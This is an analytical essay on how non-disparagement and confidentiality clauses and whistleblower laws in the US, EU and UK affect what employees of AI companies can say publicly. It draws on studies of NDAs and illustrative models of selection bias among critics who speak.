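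A better objection is that the bill is too broad. Its definition of AI includes most machine learning, and its definition of an employer is not limited to AI companies. A bank clerk who reported that a lending program broke federal law could use it, although the bill's supporters are mainly thinking of frontier laboratories. An employee who expects to lose their job could also raise a safety concern, then call the dismissal retaliation. The employer would face a high burden of proof and perhaps years of litigation. Congress could answer much of this objection by limiting the bill to developers of advanced models, but that would leave out some people who see AI cause harm elsewhere.

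The burden of proof matters because motives are hard to establish. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under the bill, if her concerns qualified, she would have to show only that they contributed to the dismissal, and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Under SB 53, concerns about children would probably not count as catastrophic risk.

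As of early December 2026, the proposal is still not law. Legisletter's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists no Senate action on the bill after May 15, 2025, when its sponsors introduced it and the Senate sent it to committee. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House had passed its version of that bill by mid-October and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The amendment becomes law only if it is in the final text. The separate bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

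Other federal bills could take protection away. A June draft in the U.S. House, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has its own whistleblower provisions. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the same effort, would replace state rules on transparency and catastrophic-risk reporting with one national standard. The press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), does not mention whistleblowers. If Congress overrode California's safety duties, employees in the state could no longer report breaches of those duties, even if the state's whistleblower provisions survived. The coalition whose letter Transparency International U.S. published supports the whistleblower bill, but not in exchange for overriding state law.

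### Europe and Britain

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. The AI Act extended that protection to reports of breaches of the Act itself, with effect from August 2, 2026. The directive covers current and former workers, contractors, volunteers and job applicants, and nobody can waive its protection by contract. It also protects reports of conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it.

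The directive also provides the protection for going to the press that OpenAI's policy mentions in its European appendix. An authority usually has three months to act on a report before the worker may turn to the press. Besides the exception for imminent danger, a worker can go to the press without first reporting to the authority if they reasonably believe it is unlikely to deal with the breach.

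The AI Act also makes more conduct reportable. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so a launch that is legal in California may breach the Act in Europe. An employee in Paris who thought their company had ignored such a risk could report it as a breach. A colleague in San Francisco could send the same evidence to the European AI Office, which has had a confidential channel for such reports since November 2025, but European rules might not protect that colleague in an American arbitration over an American contract.

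British law gives more protection to warnings about lawful conduct. Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a worker can disclose information that they reasonably believe shows a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no crime or breach of duty is involved, provided they also reasonably believe that disclosure is in the public interest. Any contract term, including the lifetime clause in Google DeepMind's London contracts, is void so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure.

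The conditions are stricter for going to the press. In most cases the worker must believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must have a good reason for not relying on the employer or a regulator, such as an earlier report that produced no result. A tribunal must also find the disclosure reasonable in all the circumstances. The worker must disclose information, not just an opinion. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who left DeepMind over its military work, might have argued that the work endangered people abroad, since the danger need not be in Britain, but she would have had to show that her facts supported this. The act would probably not have protected her for general criticism of Google's choice of customers.

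In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced tighter limits on NDAs, starting in January. Mahmood (2026), in *Andy Burnham pledges crackdown on use of NDAs to ‘silence’ victims*, reports that employers will no longer be able to use them to silence victims of crime, or workers who have experienced or witnessed harassment. Burnham wrote that NDAs should still protect "sensitive business information or commercial interests". A DeepMind researcher will therefore be freer to speak about seeing a colleague harassed, but not about seeing a manager dismiss a warning about a model.

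### One launch, two listeners

Suppose a researcher who supervised nobody tested models for dangerous capabilities at a large developer in San Francisco. The researcher resigned and, in exchange for $40,000, signed a non-disparagement clause that binds only the researcher. The researcher now wants to tell a newspaper that the company was reckless to launch a model after a week of testing, though the launch broke no law or promise.

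The clause is probably valid. The company paid new money for it, so the main objection to OpenAI's agreement does not apply. Labour law is unlikely to help the researcher, because the statement is about a product. California's exception for unlawful acts does not apply to a lawful launch. SB 53 and the securities rule do not protect a statement to a newspaper, and the federal bill would not either. The company could try to recover the $40,000 or ask an arbitrator for an order like the one Meta obtained against Sarah Wynn-Williams. If the researcher added that testing took one week, they would probably breach their confidentiality agreement too.

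If the researcher takes the same concern to California's attorney general, SB 53 may protect them when they fear that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, since assessing such risks was their job. It probably won't if they fear that the model will encourage self-harm among teenagers. It is also unclear whether the act covers them after they leave, because it refers to an "employee" and does not expressly include former ones. The researcher could argue that they were still a covered employee when they signed the exit agreement, so the company had no right to make them promise not to speak to the attorney general. The federal bill would remove that doubt by naming former employees, and it would not require the danger to be catastrophic. The company would still argue that a week of testing was an appropriate response.

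The researcher has a much stronger position if the company also broke its published safety framework. California's SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack) requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Suppose the framework promised an outside test for biological-weapons risks before every launch, and the company skipped it. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of this kind, so the researcher can report a breach of law without having to show that a catastrophe was likely.

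| What the researcher says, and to whom | California law now | Federal bill, if it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The lawful launch was reckless, to a newspaper | No protection | No protection |
| The lawful launch was reckless, to a regulator | Protection if the danger meets the catastrophic threshold; some doubt about former employees | Protection if the danger was substantial and specific and the company failed to respond appropriately |
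| The company broke its framework, to a newspaper | Arguable protection under the rule on unlawful acts | No protection |
| The company broke its framework, to a regulator | Strong protection for covered employees; some doubt about former employees | Protection only if there was also a qualifying danger or a breach of federal law |

In the last row, the federal bill protects less than California law because it covers only violations of federal law, and a breach of the framework violates state law. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the bill to cover state AI laws too.

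The researcher could realistically go to the newspaper only in the third row. They could argue that skipping the test was an unlawful act in the workplace, which no exit agreement could forbid them to disclose. The company would answer that legislators had in mind how employers treat their staff, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise going to the attorney general first. The researcher's argument also depends on what the company promised. If its framework had said only that it would use outside testers "where appropriate", the researcher might have had no breach to report to anyone.

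## How far such clauses change what people say

A former employee who has signed a non-disparagement clause and never criticises the company may be afraid of the clause, but they may also feel loyal to old colleagues, have no complaint, or want a job at another AI company that would rather not hire a public critic. Most people who stay silent give no sign of the reason, though occasionally it is obvious. In late 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, still under the arbitrator's order that Meta had won against her, appeared on stage in London with the writer Cory Doctorow. Whenever the conversation came near Facebook, she mimed sealing her lips and gestured to him to answer, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

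To measure the contracts' effect, researchers need a case in which the contracts changed while loyalty and career worries stayed about the same, as happened in three US states.

### Three states that let workers say more

In 2019 and 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using employment contracts to conceal unlawful conduct at work. California's law, in force from January 2019, went furthest. It named non-disparagement agreements, covered all unlawful acts in the workplace, and applied to contracts people had already signed. New Jersey's law, in force from March 2019, covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. Illinois's law, in force from January 2020, applied only to terms the employer had imposed without bargaining. The New Jersey and Illinois laws did not affect older contracts.

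*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) uses these laws to test whether NDAs suppress criticism. It counts non-disparagement agreements as NDAs because employers often mix the two, so its results cannot show which kind suppresses more criticism. Its main evidence is 3.65 million reviews posted between January 2015 and June 2021 on Glassdoor, where current and former employees rate their employers. Reviewers give one to five stars, write about "pros" and "cons", and can leave out their job title.

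The researchers knew from data on 33,000 workers how common NDAs were in each of 15 industries, but not which reviewers had signed one. About 41% of construction workers had an NDA, compared with 65% in the information industry and 70% in professional, scientific and technical services.

Industries with more NDAs get better reviews from employees, but that may be because companies with secrets to protect also treat their staff well. Sockin and colleagues therefore compared ratings across time, industries and states. If NDAs had been suppressing bad reviews, the ratings of California's information companies should have fallen after the state's law limiting NDAs took effect in January 2019. They should also have fallen by more than the ratings of California's construction companies, where fewer workers had NDAs. Comparing industries within a state also removes the effect of other reforms from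 the same period, such as new harassment training, as long as they affected both industries equally. Because information companies might have been getting worse everywhere, the researchers subtracted the change in the ratings gap between the two industries in states without such a law.

They estimated that the laws lowered ratings by 0.27 stars in an industry where everyone had an NDA, relative to one where nobody did. About 60% of workers in the average industry had one, so the average effect was about 0.16 stars (0.27 × 0.6).

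| Measure | Average in the sample | Change in an average industry | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating | 3.48 | −0.16 | −5% |
| One-star reviews | 14.3% | +2.3 points | +16% |
| Five-star reviews | 32.3% | −4.7 points | −14% |
| Reviews that mention harassment or bullying | 1.9% | +0.4 points | +22% |
| Reviewers who hid their job title, among reviews of one to three stars | 16.0% | −3.6 points | −23% |

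The last row, which matters for anyone who relies on insiders, shows that critics became more willing to reveal their jobs, most of all when they mentioned harassment. People usually hide more about themselves when they criticise an employer, so a rise in criticism should have brought more concealment. The greater openness is what one would expect if critics had become less afraid of retaliation.

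Reviewers also wrote more about the drawbacks of their jobs and no more about the advantages. Sockin and colleagues report that the "cons" section grew by 7.8%, but that figure seems to apply to an industry where everyone has an NDA. Their estimate implies growth of about 4.6% in an average industry.

The study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with slightly larger effects. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%. The fall was concentrated among companies that already had low ratings, so the NDAs had mostly been inflating the ratings of bad employers.

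### Could something else explain the change?

Loyalty and indifference are poor explanations, since neither is likely to have dropped suddenly in NDA-heavy industries in three states. Worsening workplaces could also lower ratings, but an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety and other working conditions improved after states limited NDAs.

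The pandemic is a more serious worry. It began about ten weeks after the Illinois law took effect, and it may have hit particular industries harder in some states than in others, which the three comparisons would not correct for. Some people may also have spoken up because NDAs were in the news, rather than because the law had changed. News coverage of NDAs peaked shortly before the laws took effect, and when Sockin and colleagues accounted for it, the effect on ratings shrank by 20% and the effect on hidden job titles by 27%.

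Sexual-harassment charges filed with the EEOC also rose, by 26%. An NDA could not lawfully have prevented those charges, so the rise might mean people had misunderstood their contracts. This is weaker evidence than the reviews, though, because the EEOC data do not separate industries and the three states were passing other harassment laws at the time.

In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found that after states weakened NDAs, the press covered the affected companies more, and more negatively, especially on legal issues and social responsibility. The increase was concentrated among companies with large workforces and high media visibility. AI developers are highly visible, but most have far fewer employees than a retailer or a bank.

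### From Glassdoor to AI laboratories

These studies make it likely that silence clauses also suppress some criticism at AI companies, but they don't show how much. Daniel Kokotajlo believed he was risking $1.7 million of equity. A typical Glassdoor reviewer isn't risking that much and is anonymous. Sockin and colleagues expected anonymity to weaken the effect they measured, because it already gave reviewers some protection. A former safety researcher who publishes under their own name has no such protection, and an anonymous one may have little, because a single accurate detail about a six-person meeting can identify the source.

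On the other hand, AI researchers can often afford a lawyer and find another job quickly, which should make them harder to intimidate. Many also joined because they believed in the company's mission, so they would keep some criticism to themselves even without these clauses.

The subject matter also differs, because the state laws freed people to talk about unlawful conduct, while much of what worries AI safety staff is legal. Ratings of career opportunities and senior management also fell, though a poor career path is rarely illegal. Workers may have taken the laws as general permission to speak, without studying the limits. If so, a law or company announcement might also lead AI employees to speak about more than its wording covers, and a clause might scare them away from topics it doesn't restrict.

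An average rating is also a poor guide to rare events. Losing a few of the thousands of reviews that job seekers read does little harm, but the public may depend on one of a handful of people to learn what happened in a meeting at an AI company. A clause that silenced one former employee in twenty would barely change the average opinion of a company, but it could still keep a regulator from learning a fact it needed.

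### Clauses that no court would enforce

Many silence clauses are partly or wholly unenforceable, but they may still deter people from speaking. The best evidence for this comes from non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to join a competitor. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used nationally representative data on 11,500 people in the US labour force. It found that people with non-competes changed jobs less and, when they did move, were more likely to avoid competitors. This was true both in states that enforce the clauses and in states that do not, such as California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

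This is a correlation, and employers may use non-competes for the kind of worker who would have stayed anyway. But there is also direct evidence that people misunderstand the law. In research by Prescott and Starr that Jotwell reviewed, about 75% of employees in states that enforce non-competes believed they were enforceable, as did about 70% in states that do not enforce them. Most people seem to assume that a signed contract is binding, wherever they live. Employees who wrongly believed non-competes were enforceable put less effort into looking for other jobs.

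Prescott and Starr also told employees what the law was. This changed their beliefs and some of their plans, but an unenforceable clause remained a factor in whether they would take a new job.

A clause can keep people quiet even if a court would not enforce it. An employee who knows a clause is void can still be sued over it and have to pay a lawyer to prove that it is void. Others feel bound by a promise whether or not it is enforceable, as Beth Barnes did after signing OpenAI's exit agreement. Companies can also often get what they want without going to court. Sockin and colleagues quote an employment lawyer's advice that "a strong letter" with a copy of the agreement may persuade someone to take down a bad review.

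An NDA sometimes silences people even when the company sends no letter. Pariss Athena, a Black woman who had interned at a large technology company, described on a podcast the racism she had experienced there. Almost as soon as the episode came out, she asked the host to remove it, because she had forgotten she was under an NDA and now feared the legal consequences.

A silence clause may be even more effective than a non-compete, because the person who obeys it gives up less. Someone who turns down a competitor's offer may lose a large pay rise, yet many apparently do so because of a clause that a court would not enforce. Public criticism of a former employer usually earns the critic nothing, so a much smaller fear could be enough to prevent it. Google DeepMind's London staff told reporters that their lifetime clause was intimidating even if unenforceable, and they were probably right about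 its effect, whether or not Google intended it.

Prescott and Starr's experiment also suggests that some former employees will still hesitate to speak after a company promises not to enforce a clause.

### What AI staff report about their fears

Surveys of AI workers measure fear more directly. The most striking results come from a Movchan Agency survey, which *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) described in October. In that survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. As reasons, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

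These percentages mean little without knowing how many people Movchan asked and how it found them. "AI workers" could also include many people who have never worked at a frontier lab. If the figures are accurate, they suggest that worries about careers and equity would keep many people quiet even without a silence clause. They are not evidence about the clauses themselves, because ordinary confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements don't forbid employees to raise concerns in internal meetings.

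AIWI, formerly called OAISIS, ran an anonymous survey of people closer to the frontier. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes responses but gives no sample size. One employee had not known of any government channels for whistleblowers and believed that "utilizing them would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed". That belief was wrong for a report of securities fraud, but may well have been right for a report of a danger that broke no law. Another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A third thought that anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns, but would have preferred a proper channel.

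In interviews with current and former insiders at frontier companies, AIWI also found that a large share did not know of or understand their company's internal reporting system. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a former insider reported that managers would automatically learn if someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. Employees at that company could not use the training to learn their rights without their manager knowing.

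People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues, but the most frightened may not talk to it. So the answers AIWI collected show that these fears and misunderstandings exist, but not how common they are.

A newer survey, which AIWI designed with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, may do better. To keep out impostors, it has access controls and includes questions about trivial details that only someone working at these companies would know. It also includes questions about barriers to speaking up, and AIWI plans to publish a report. But respondents need not name their employer, which would make it hard to compare companies with and without silence clauses. The survey is also for employees, so it may miss people who signed an agreement when they left.

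Transformer points to other reasons for silence. Most OpenAI staff can be dismissed at will and could lose large future payouts. The company's whistleblowing channels also run through its legal team, which would have to defend the company. Companies can discourage even discussion of reporting channels. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, had sent a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign to publish whistleblowing policies.

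Some people still speak despite these clauses. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, although confidentiality agreements normally cover unreleased models. Wilkins quoted a DeepMind employee, speaking anonymously about the London clause, who said that such disclosures are often "the only way that people find out about the harms". The contracts may affect how people speak as much as whether they speak. Looser NDAs led more Glassdoor critics to show their job titles. Tighter contracts at AI companies may push criticism into anonymous briefings, where readers can't judge how much the speaker knew.

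### OpenAI's release as a before-and-after test

In May 2024 OpenAI promised to release most former employees from their non-disparagement clauses. This seems to offer a test of whether the clauses had been holding back criticism. If they had, former employees should have criticized the company more afterwards.

To measure how much OpenAI's exit agreement changed what people said, a researcher would need a list of everyone who signed it and the date OpenAI released each of them. The researcher would then count each person's public criticisms of OpenAI for perhaps a year before and a year after their release, using the same definition of criticism throughout. They would also count praise, because people who are newly free to speak may say more of everything. Nobody appears to have published such a count, and outsiders don't have a reliable list of signers.

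The count would also need a comparison group, and the obvious candidates all have flaws. Former employees who refused to sign were free to speak throughout, but they probably refused because they were unusually keen to speak. People with mutual clauses stayed bound, but they may mostly be senior figures who left to found a competitor. Anthropic began removing its own clauses on June 1, so its former staff would not be a good comparison either. Former DeepMind staff in London are perhaps the best choice because they remained under their lifetime clause, but they did not experience the same events that month as OpenAI's former staff.

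Criticism could have increased that month even if OpenAI had not released anyone from its agreements. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from the company, Vox published the contracts, and reporters sought interviews with former employees. On June 4, coverage of the *Right to Warn* letter, including Burga's *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (2024), gave critics another reason to come forward. The causes are hard to separate even among the letter's signers. Jacob Hilton had been released, which might explain why he spoke, but the release cannot explain why Kokotajlo did, because he had never accepted the exit agreement.

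The small number of people is just as much of a problem. AIWI reviewed the known cases of AI whistleblowers across the whole industry, and the identities of only six were public. Suppose that, of 300 people who had signed OpenAI's agreement, six criticised the company in the year before the release and twelve in the year after. Criticism would have doubled, but even if the release had made no difference and each of the eighteen had been equally likely to speak in either year, at least twelve would have spoken in the second year about one time in eight.

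It is also hard to tell why former employees did not reveal much more after May 2024. The clauses may have been holding back very little. But confidentiality agreements still bound former employees, and many still held equity, so the release mainly freed them to give opinions. Someone who had left in 2021 might also have had nothing current to say by then, and others, like Neel Nanda at Anthropic, may have had only mild criticisms.

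Google may provide a better test. If it removes the lifetime clause from its old London contracts, the change will affect many people on a known date, so researchers could start collecting data beforehand. They could compare the London staff with DeepMind colleagues in countries where the contracts have no such clause, since both groups would see the same news about the same employer. AIWI could help by asking its respondents, now and again after the change, whether they have signed a non-disparagement clause and whether it has ever stopped them from saying something.

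## Which departures reach the public record

Silence clauses probably reduce the number of former employees who criticise AI companies, and they may also change which ones do. The argument that they change the mix of critics has three premises:

1. Speaking publicly about a former employer has a cost.
2. The cost falls mainly on people who criticise the employer.
3. People speak when the importance they attach to speaking exceeds the cost.

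If these are all true, the critics outsiders hear from will be unusually alarmed or aggrieved, wealthy enough not to mind losing money, or willing to lose it anyway. This is *selection bias*, an error that arises when the cases people observe differ systematically from those they don't.

### When a critic decides to speak

The premises amount to a rule: speak if V > pE + L + R.

V is the value a person places on speaking, measured as the most they would pay to do it. E is the worth of their equity and p is the chance of losing it by speaking, so pE is their expected loss. L is the legal risk, the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by what it would cost them. R is the harm to their career and friendships.

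For example, a former employee with $1 million of equity might think there is a 5% chance of losing it, which makes pE $50,000. If they put the legal risk at $20,000 and the damage to their career at $30,000, they will speak only if doing so is worth more than $100,000 to them. If the company then convincingly gives up its power over the equity and its right to sue, the threshold falls to $30,000, and people with less serious concerns start to speak. Few people make this calculation, but the rule is still useful if people become less likely to speak as their expected losses rise.

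The legal risk can be large even for someone with no equity. OpenAI's old exit agreement made signers liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach. The post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that, in principle, a critical blog post could have cost its writer far more than they owned.

People can meet the condition because they care a great deal about speaking or because they have little to lose by it. The second group is easy to overlook, since critics who gave something up attract more attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction, belongs to this second group. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he gave up his equity by leaving after four months, because stock vests only after six. He would have lost it even if he had said nothing. By the time he spoke, he had no Anthropic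 equity left for anyone to threaten, so pE was zero.

The prospect of large losses keeps people out of the public record, which complicates the popular idea that the record is full of people who lost a lot by speaking. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, make the same point about the whistleblowers they studied. They could observe only people who had expected speaking to be worth the losses, so the losses they observed understate what the average potential whistleblower would have faced. If the rule is right, the record overrepresents people willing to lose a lot and people who had little to lose, but not necessarily people who actually lost a lot.

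### Do people really decide this way?

There is good evidence that employees suffer for speaking out. Dyck and colleagues examined 27 cases in which employees exposed fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The employee hid their identity in 37% of the cases. Of those whose names became known, 82% lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed. The comparison with people leaving AI companies is imperfect, because fraud is a far more serious accusation than a hasty safety review and a company cannot dismiss someone who has already left.

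But it can still make speaking harder for them. Sarah Wynn-Williams, whom an arbitrator ordered to stop disparaging Meta, wrote in November 2026 that she had begun to censor herself without meaning to. "You worry which word will produce the next legal letter," she wrote (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*). Her lawyers say that Meta monitors her public appearances, including those unrelated to her book.

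The premise that the burden of speaking publicly falls mainly on critics is mostly right. A non-disparagement clause restricts only criticism, by definition. A confidentiality agreement also covers good news, but a company has little reason to complain when someone leaks that. Some burdens fall on anyone who becomes well known. In a forum thread started by the user simeon_c, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he was "a bit scared of media attention", and an enthusiastic former employee might be too.

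The weakest premise is that people weigh these costs against the value of speaking. Financial penalties never influenced Beth Barnes of METR, who had assumed that OpenAI's exit agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. In her comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she said that confidentiality also discourages criticism, as does the informal power of AI companies, which can become less keen to collaborate on research or make life harder for a critic's former colleagues. Many researchers also want to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

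Her account suggests that R may be larger than pE and L for some people, though it does not refute the rule. If so, releasing them from a contract would change little. Her account also suggests that outsiders will hear too little from evaluators, because their work depends on access to the companies and a reputation for neutrality.

Surveys from other industries also suggest that fear is only part of why people stay silent. The CFA Institute summarised a 2011 survey of US workers in which fewer than half (46%) of those who had seen wrongdoing and not reported it gave fear of retaliation as a reason.

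However, people seem to respond to money. US law lets someone who exposes fraud against the government collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found such lawsuits in 29% of the cases with a named employee, and three settled suits paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. If large rewards encourage people to come forward, then large penalties presumably discourage them.

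### Volunteers tend to have strong views

People who volunteer an opinion about an employer are unusual even when no contract deters others from speaking. Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, in *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, compared Glassdoor reviews that people posted unprompted with reviews that people posted because the site required one before showing them more content. After adjusting for differences between the reviewers, they found that unprompted reviewers were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give their employer one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five.

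The researchers also ran an experiment in which some participants had to rate their employer and others could decline. The average was 4.02 stars when rating was compulsory and 2.30 when it was optional. Selection alone can't explain a gap that large. Two-thirds of the people with a choice gave a rating, so even if everyone who declined would have given five stars, the group's average would have been only about 3.2. The researchers may have counted refusals as zero stars, in which case the volunteers averaged about 3.4. People with complaints would still have been more likely to volunteer, but the effect would be much smaller than the published figures suggest.

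Economists have found a similar pattern in models of public meetings. *Meetings with Costly Participation* (Rosenthal, Osborne and Turner, 2000) models a meeting that anyone may attend, where attending takes time and effort and the decision is a compromise between the people who turn up. *Understanding Participatory Democracy* (Osborne, 2000) explains the model with a parents' meeting about homework, where the outcome is the median of the attendees' preferences. A parent who wants no homework, and expects a wide range of views in the room, might move the outcome from 30 minutes a day to 27.5 at most, which is too little to justify giving up an evening. Attending is worthwhile only when the others have split into two distant camps of equal size, because one more person can then change the result substantially. The model therefore predicts that few people attend and that those who do have extreme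 views.

Turner and Weninger (2005), in *Meetings with Costly Participation*, found the same tendency in real meetings about regulating a clam fishery on the US east coast. Firms that preferred extreme policies were much more likely to take part than firms that preferred moderate ones.

The model does not carry over directly, because nobody takes the median of former employees' opinions. But a mild critic of an AI company may reason much like the parent who stays at home. If they think one more lukewarm opinion would change nothing, they will see little value in giving it, and even a small deterrent will keep them quiet.

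### One hundred leavers

An invented example shows what a silence clause could add to this. Suppose 100 people leave a company, of whom 50 are content, 35 are mildly critical and 15 are seriously critical. Those with stronger feelings are more likely to speak, and the clause deters only the critics.

| | Content | Mildly critical | Gravely critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Share who speak without a clause | 10% | 20% | 60% |
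| People who speak without a clause | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Share who speak with a clause | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| People who speak with a clause | 5 | 0.7 | 3 |

The clause reduces the number of public critics from 16 to an average of 3.7 and raises the share of them with grave concerns from 56% to 81%. Among all 50 critics who left, 15 have grave concerns, or 30%. Public criticism was already more severe than private criticism before the clause, and the clause widens the gap.

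The clause makes criticism look rarer, while making typical criticism look more severe. Half of all leavers are critical. Without the clause, 16 of the 21 people who speak are critics (76%), so counting voices would overstate how common criticism is. With the clause, critics make up 43% of those who speak, so the same count would understate it.

Mild critics may be entirely missing from the record. If each of the 35 decides independently and has a 2% chance of speaking, there is about a 49% chance that none will. Outsiders would then hear only from people who think the company is fine and people who think it is dangerous, and might conclude that nobody who worked there held a view in between.

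The result about severity depends on the clause deterring mild critics more than grave ones. One reason to expect this is that someone who barely thought it worthwhile to speak will give up when the risk rises a little. But a company is more likely to act on a grave accusation than a mild complaint, so p and L may rise with the seriousness of the criticism. Suppose the clause cut the speaking rate of mild critics from 20% to 10% and that of grave critics from 60% to 6%. On average, 3.5 mild and 0.9 grave critics would speak. Grave critics would then make up 20% of those who speak, compared with 30% of all critics, and the public record would make criticism look both rarer and milder than it is.

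Which of these is more realistic probably depends on when the company imposes the penalty. OpenAI threatened people with losing their equity if they refused to sign, before they had criticised anything. Mild and grave critics with the same equity therefore stood to lose the same amount, and only those who cared most about speaking would have refused. Once someone has signed, however, the company can choose which breaches to pursue. Meta took action over a memoir that accused its executives of misconduct, but might well have ignored a passing complaint about the management.

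### Resignations and dismissals

The direction of the bias also depends on what makes people sign. Suppose that of another 100 leavers, 80 resign and the company dismisses 20, and that eight people in each group would criticise the company publicly if no clause stopped them. Without such clauses, dismissed people would then make up half of the public critics but only a fifth of the leavers. That imbalance is plausible, since losing a job often leaves people with a grievance.

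The table shows how three kinds of clause would change this. It assumes that 90% of the dismissed critics sign a severance clause and comply with it, and that each of the other two clauses silences 90% of the critics it applies to.

| Clause | Critics who resigned | Critics whom the company dismissed | Dismissed people's share of critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Tied to severance | 8 | 0.8 | 9% |
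| Tied to vested equity, affecting only those who resign | 0.8 | 8 | 91% |
| Signed by everyone at hiring | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |

Under the severance clause, nearly all public criticism comes from people who left by choice, so outsiders would hear almost nothing about how the company treats people it wants to get rid of, including any it fired for raising concerns. Under the equity clause, nearly all public criticism comes from people who may hold a grudge, which makes it easier for the company to dismiss. A clause signed at hiring, like the one at Google DeepMind in London, leaves the mix of critics unchanged but silences most of them.

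Real clauses do not always affect only one of these groups. OpenAI's equity agreement required a release from anyone who left with vested units, so it could also have silenced people the company had dismissed. The contrast holds only if dismissed people tend to have less vested equity to protect, perhaps because many had worked there for less than a year, or have already lost it. If the equity clause silenced half of the dismissed critics in the example, dismissed people would still make up 83% of the critics who spoke.

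The severance figure also depends on who signs. Angry people may be less willing than others to take money to stay silent. If only half of the dismissed critics signed, dismissed employees would make up a third of the public critics rather than 9%.

Dismissal can also give people more reason to speak, because they have something to answer. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers said that the company had punished them for being outspoken (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). They also claimed that the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported the company's response to that claim.

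Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and said they believed they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. They also wrote that they had not told the media about their dismissals and would have preferred to stay out of the spotlight. But once the news was out, silence would have left the accusations unanswered. People in this position can enter the public record without wanting to, and the rule does not cover them until the story has broken.

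Their letter also shows that dismissed employees are not always hostile to the company. They wrote that they were "immensely proud" to have worked at OpenAI, and most of their recommendations were for it to continue its earlier practices. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired in April 2024 for leaking, published a 165-page paper that June. Platformer described it as being about the path to superintelligence and its dangers, rather than about how the company had treated him.

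### Seniority, rivals and shareholdings

Senior employees know more about how a company makes decisions, so their accounts would be the most useful to the public. They also tend to have more equity. At a 5% chance of losing that equity, someone with $20 million of it faces an expected loss of $1 million, compared with $20,000 for someone with $400,000. Senior employees will therefore stay silent unless they care far more about speaking than junior employees do, and knowing more about the company's decisions does not guarantee that they care more.

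Some evidence suggests that status makes people more willing to speak. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the financial analysts who exposed a fraud were top-ranked, compared with about 10% of other analysts covering the same companies. They suggest that successful analysts may be more credible and less worried about retaliation. But these analysts did not work for the companies they exposed, and a senior employee with most of their wealth in company shares is in a weaker position.

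Once former employees have sold their equity, the company has less to threaten them with, and those who are rich can also afford a lawyer. Barnes, for example, had sold all her OpenAI equity before the controversy, to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest with her work at METR. The senior people most likely to speak are probably those who have already sold their equity.

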